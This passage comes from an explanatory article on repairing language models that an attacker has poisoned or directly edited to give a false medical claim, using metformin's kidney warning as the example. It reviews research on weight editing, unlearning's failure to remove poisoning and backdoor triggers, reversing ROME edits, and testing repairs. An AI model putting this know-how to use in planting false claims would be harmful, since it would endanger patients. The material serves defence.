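They then trained three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only selected parts of each network. Models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer to multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than those edited elsewhere. The other models had mostly learned to complete the one sentence used in training.

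The researchers also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes, then tested them on the other half. Models edited at the locations identified by tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly removed facts, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup layers. In a repaired model, the recovered fact would be the planted claim, which a hospital might revive by accident if it later fine-tuned the model on its own notes.

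The advantage was less clear in other tests. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, most choices of layer worked about equally well. In a test on general facts, retraining brought back hardly any of them, whichever layers the team had edited.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose in advance which weights would store particular facts, so they knew where the model stored them. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion weights on the personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They split the people into six groups, and training on a group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

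Leading removal methods stopped the models from giving the details, but mostly by changing the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers specified which weights to change, even a simple method erased the details and resisted the attacks. Nobody knows which weights to change in an ordinary medical model, where training can spread a claim across all of them. Still, the result supports Guo and colleagues, since choosing the right weights seems to matter little for changing an answer but a good deal for removing the information that produced it.

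### Editing rare biomedical facts

Metformin's kidney warning appears in many texts, but an attacker might choose a claim about a rare disease. Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, tested editing on triples (subject, relation, object) from SNOMED CT, a large clinical terminology. They used software to count the PubMed documents that mention both the subject and the object of each triple, and called a triple rare if there were fewer than ten. Of the 28,375 test triples, 22,952 (81%) were rare. The count doesn't show whether a document states the relation between the two terms.

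The table gives the results for rare triples.

| Method | Correct on the edited question | Correct on rewordings | Out-of-scope answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 68.4% | 83.7% |
| MEMIT (spreads the edit over several layers) | 86.2% | 47.4% | 98.1% |
| MEND (a trained network computes the edit) | 91.3% | 46.8% | 89.6% |
| IKE (puts the fact in the prompt) | 83.9% | 43.7% | 97.8% |
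| Fine-tuning one layer | 32.5% | 40.4% | 96.8% |

ROME was best at inserting the fact but still failed on nearly a third of the rewordings. It also changed about one in six answers that should have stayed the same, which is a high rate for a medical model. Fine-tuning scored poorly here but perfectly in Meng and colleagues' tests, so its score probably depends heavily on the training settings.

ROME was only slightly more accurate on common triples. For triples whose terms appeared together in at least 1,000 documents, it got 72.5% of rewordings right, four points more. In a separate test of BioMedLM, a biomedical model, ROME raised accuracy on rare triples by about 52%, but accuracy on them was still about 16% lower, in relative terms, than on common ones.

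Yi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to subjects with several correct answers, which appear in 90.4% of the rare triples. A drug may have five contraindications, but each test question accepts only one. Some of the gap may come from giving models no credit for naming another correct contraindication. In a real repair, inserting one contraindication could also displace another. After adding the kidney warning, the repairer should check that the model still gives metformin's other warnings.

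These edits added true facts that the models often lacked. Yi and colleagues did not plant false claims first, so their results don't show how well editing works against a false answer that the model already tends to give.

### Training on true statements

Further training doesn't require knowing where the model stores the claim, but whoever does it must know what to correct. A hospital can use it on a commercial model if the company offers fine-tuning. The main danger is that the training also changes answers about other drugs, just as fine-tuning GPT-J changed its answers about related subjects.

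Guo and colleagues reduced this risk by minimising three losses together:

L = λ₁L(new answer) + λ₂L(facts to keep) + λ₃L(ordinary text).

The λs set how much each loss counts. For the metformin repair, the facts to keep could include the drug's use in type 2 diabetes, its other contraindications and the kidney advice for similar drugs. Ordinary text helps preserve the model's general ability.

Training on correct answers may not be enough. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, training on true capitals restored the model's answers but not always its decisions. It would make sense to include patient cases with eGFRs of 22, 40 and 90 and the appropriate treatment for each, since Cho and colleagues found that training on treatment decisions worked better than exam-style training, though their model was not poisoned.

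### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, using much less computation than retraining. To remove a planted claim this way, the person repairing the model would supply the poisoned documents. If the model also learned correct statements about metformin, removing the documents' influence should restore the correct answer.

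Removing a planted claim often doesn't work in practice. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight removal methods under generous conditions in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. Each method received all the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. One method continued training on the clean data, and another reversed the training updates for the poisoned examples. Others retrained the last few layers or weakened the weights that mattered most to the poison.

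The researchers tested an image classifier and a small GPT-2 model that judged whether film reviews were positive. In one attack on GPT-2, a word such as "Disney" triggered the wrong judgement. None of the methods removed every kind of poison, and a method that worked in one setting often failed in another.

An attack that poisoned 2.5% of the data lowered the image classifier's overall accuracy to 69.6%. Continued training raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained without the poisoned data. But continued training typically failed against attacks on particular inputs, which are more like a planted claim. Reversing the updates after the attack on overall accuracy left the classifier guessing at random.

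Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoning is hard to undo. Poisoned examples moved the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing their effect takes more training. They also moved the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so training on clean data doesn't reverse the change. The researchers tested these explanations only on much simpler models. A false drug claim may be easier to counter, because correct statements about the drug directly contradict it.

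Their results also cast doubt on a common test of unlearning, which checks whether the model still predicts the deleted examples unusually well. Most methods passed this test. The researchers then used a more sensitive test, which looked for traces in the model of known random noise they had added to some training examples. This test showed that the deleted data still influenced the model.

*MUBox* (2025) likewise found that how well poison could be removed from image classifiers varied greatly with the attack. Some newer work is more encouraging for cases where only part of the poison is known. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens weights that matter more to the deleted data than to the rest, removed one kind of trigger when given only 10% of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster's improved version cut the average loss of accuracy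 from 5.68% to 1.41%.

A trigger is the same in every poisoned example, which may be why a few examples are enough to find the weights involved. Documents that repeat one false claim also have that claim in common, so the method might work on them too. But the original version was among the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, so I don't expect it to work on every attack.

Unlearning may also damage other medical knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared different models using the same data and unlearning methods. Models that represented different pieces of knowledge more separately forgot the targeted knowledge with less damage to the rest. Metformin's kidney warning may be a difficult case, because its representation probably overlaps heavily with those of the drug's uses and other drugs' warnings.

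### Undoing a malicious edit

A direct edit to the weights is easier to reverse than poisoned training because it adds a simple term to a matrix. A repairer who has a clean copy of the model can restore the original matrix without knowing what the edit did. If the hospital has fine-tuned the model since the edit, the repairer can instead subtract the difference between the edited and clean matrices, which keeps most of the later training. That training may have adapted to the edit, so the repaired model would need testing.

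A second ROME edit can also cancel the first. Suppose the attacker used ROME to give metformin the value vₐ, and the repairer edits the same layer with the same key and the same C to give it vᵣ. The second edit adds

(vᵣ − vₐ)gᵀ / (gᵀk\*).

Adding the two edits together removes vₐ completely, leaving the matrix the repairer would have got by editing the original model. If the repairer chooses a different layer, the attacker's edit stays in the weights and the new edit has to override it. The model might give the right answer in both cases, so testing its answer would not show whether the attacker's edit had been removed or only overridden.

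Someone repairing a model without a clean copy might look for the edit inside the matrix. Youssef and colleagues found simple patterns in edited matrices, and removing the strongest one would undo most of the change in GPT2-XL. In Llama 3, that pattern had little in common with the edit, so removing it would mostly damage the original model.

### Supplying the correct fact

In retrieval, a search program finds a relevant passage, such as the kidney section of the metformin label, and adds it to the prompt without changing the model's weights. This also works on commercial models, and it can correct false claims that nobody has discovered, as long as the reference covers them.

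In Li and colleagues' test of single medical facts, adding retrieved text to the prompt improved nearly every model's accuracy. Llama-3-8B rose from 71% to 89%, and the medical model Meditron-7B from 82% to 92%. Accuracy fell only for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 56% to 34.5%. With retrieved text, it accepted 96% of the true statements but also 86% of the false ones, apparently because it treated any related passage as support.

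The test was easier than real use. The researchers built the questions from the same collection of facts that the program searched, so the collection contained the exact answer for every true statement. A drug label is much longer than a single fact, and the search might find the section on uses but miss the warning. The models also contained no planted claim to correct.

Retrieval is a sensible temporary measure while someone repairs the model, but the model can still repeat the planted claim whenever the search fails. Poisoned reference material could also mislead it, as often happened in Omar and colleagues' tests.

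### Testing a repair

Testers should first ask the repaired model the original question in many forms, including multiple choice, patient language and other languages. The person doing the repair shouldn't see these questions beforehand, because the questions could end up in the training text, and a good score would then show little more than memorisation. If token probabilities are available, testers should also check that the right answer is more probable than the wrong one by about the same margin as for similar warnings that nobody tampered with.

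Related questions should test both the claim and its limits. For metformin, the tester could use the brand name Glucophage, start from kidney disease instead of the drug, and ask about patients with eGFRs of 22, 40 and 90. The model should still recommend metformin where it is appropriate and list its other contraindications. The tester should also ask the same kidney questions about similar drugs, since the edit is most likely to have unintentionally changed those answers.

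General tests can miss damage to closely related facts. In Meng and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%. But on closely related subjects, the share of prompts where the model rated the correct answer more likely fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

The model's decisions need to be tested separately, using paired patient cases like those described in the previous section. If the model now states the eGFR limit correctly but still prescribes metformin to a patient with an eGFR of 22, the repair has not fixed the most important error.

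The tester also needs to check a random sample of other medical claims before and after the repair. If none of 300 answers changes, the tester can be about 95% confident that the repair changed fewer than 1% of answers in the collection the sample came from. In a collection of 10,000 claims, almost 100 answers could still have changed, so a larger sample is better.

Finally, auditors should briefly fine-tune a copy of the repaired model and ask about metformin again. The training text could be ordinary hospital notes or, for a harsher test, a few of the original poisoned documents. Even a clean model might learn the false claim from those documents, so auditors should also fine-tune a clean predecessor on them. If the repaired copy learns the claim much faster, the repair probably left part of it in the weights.
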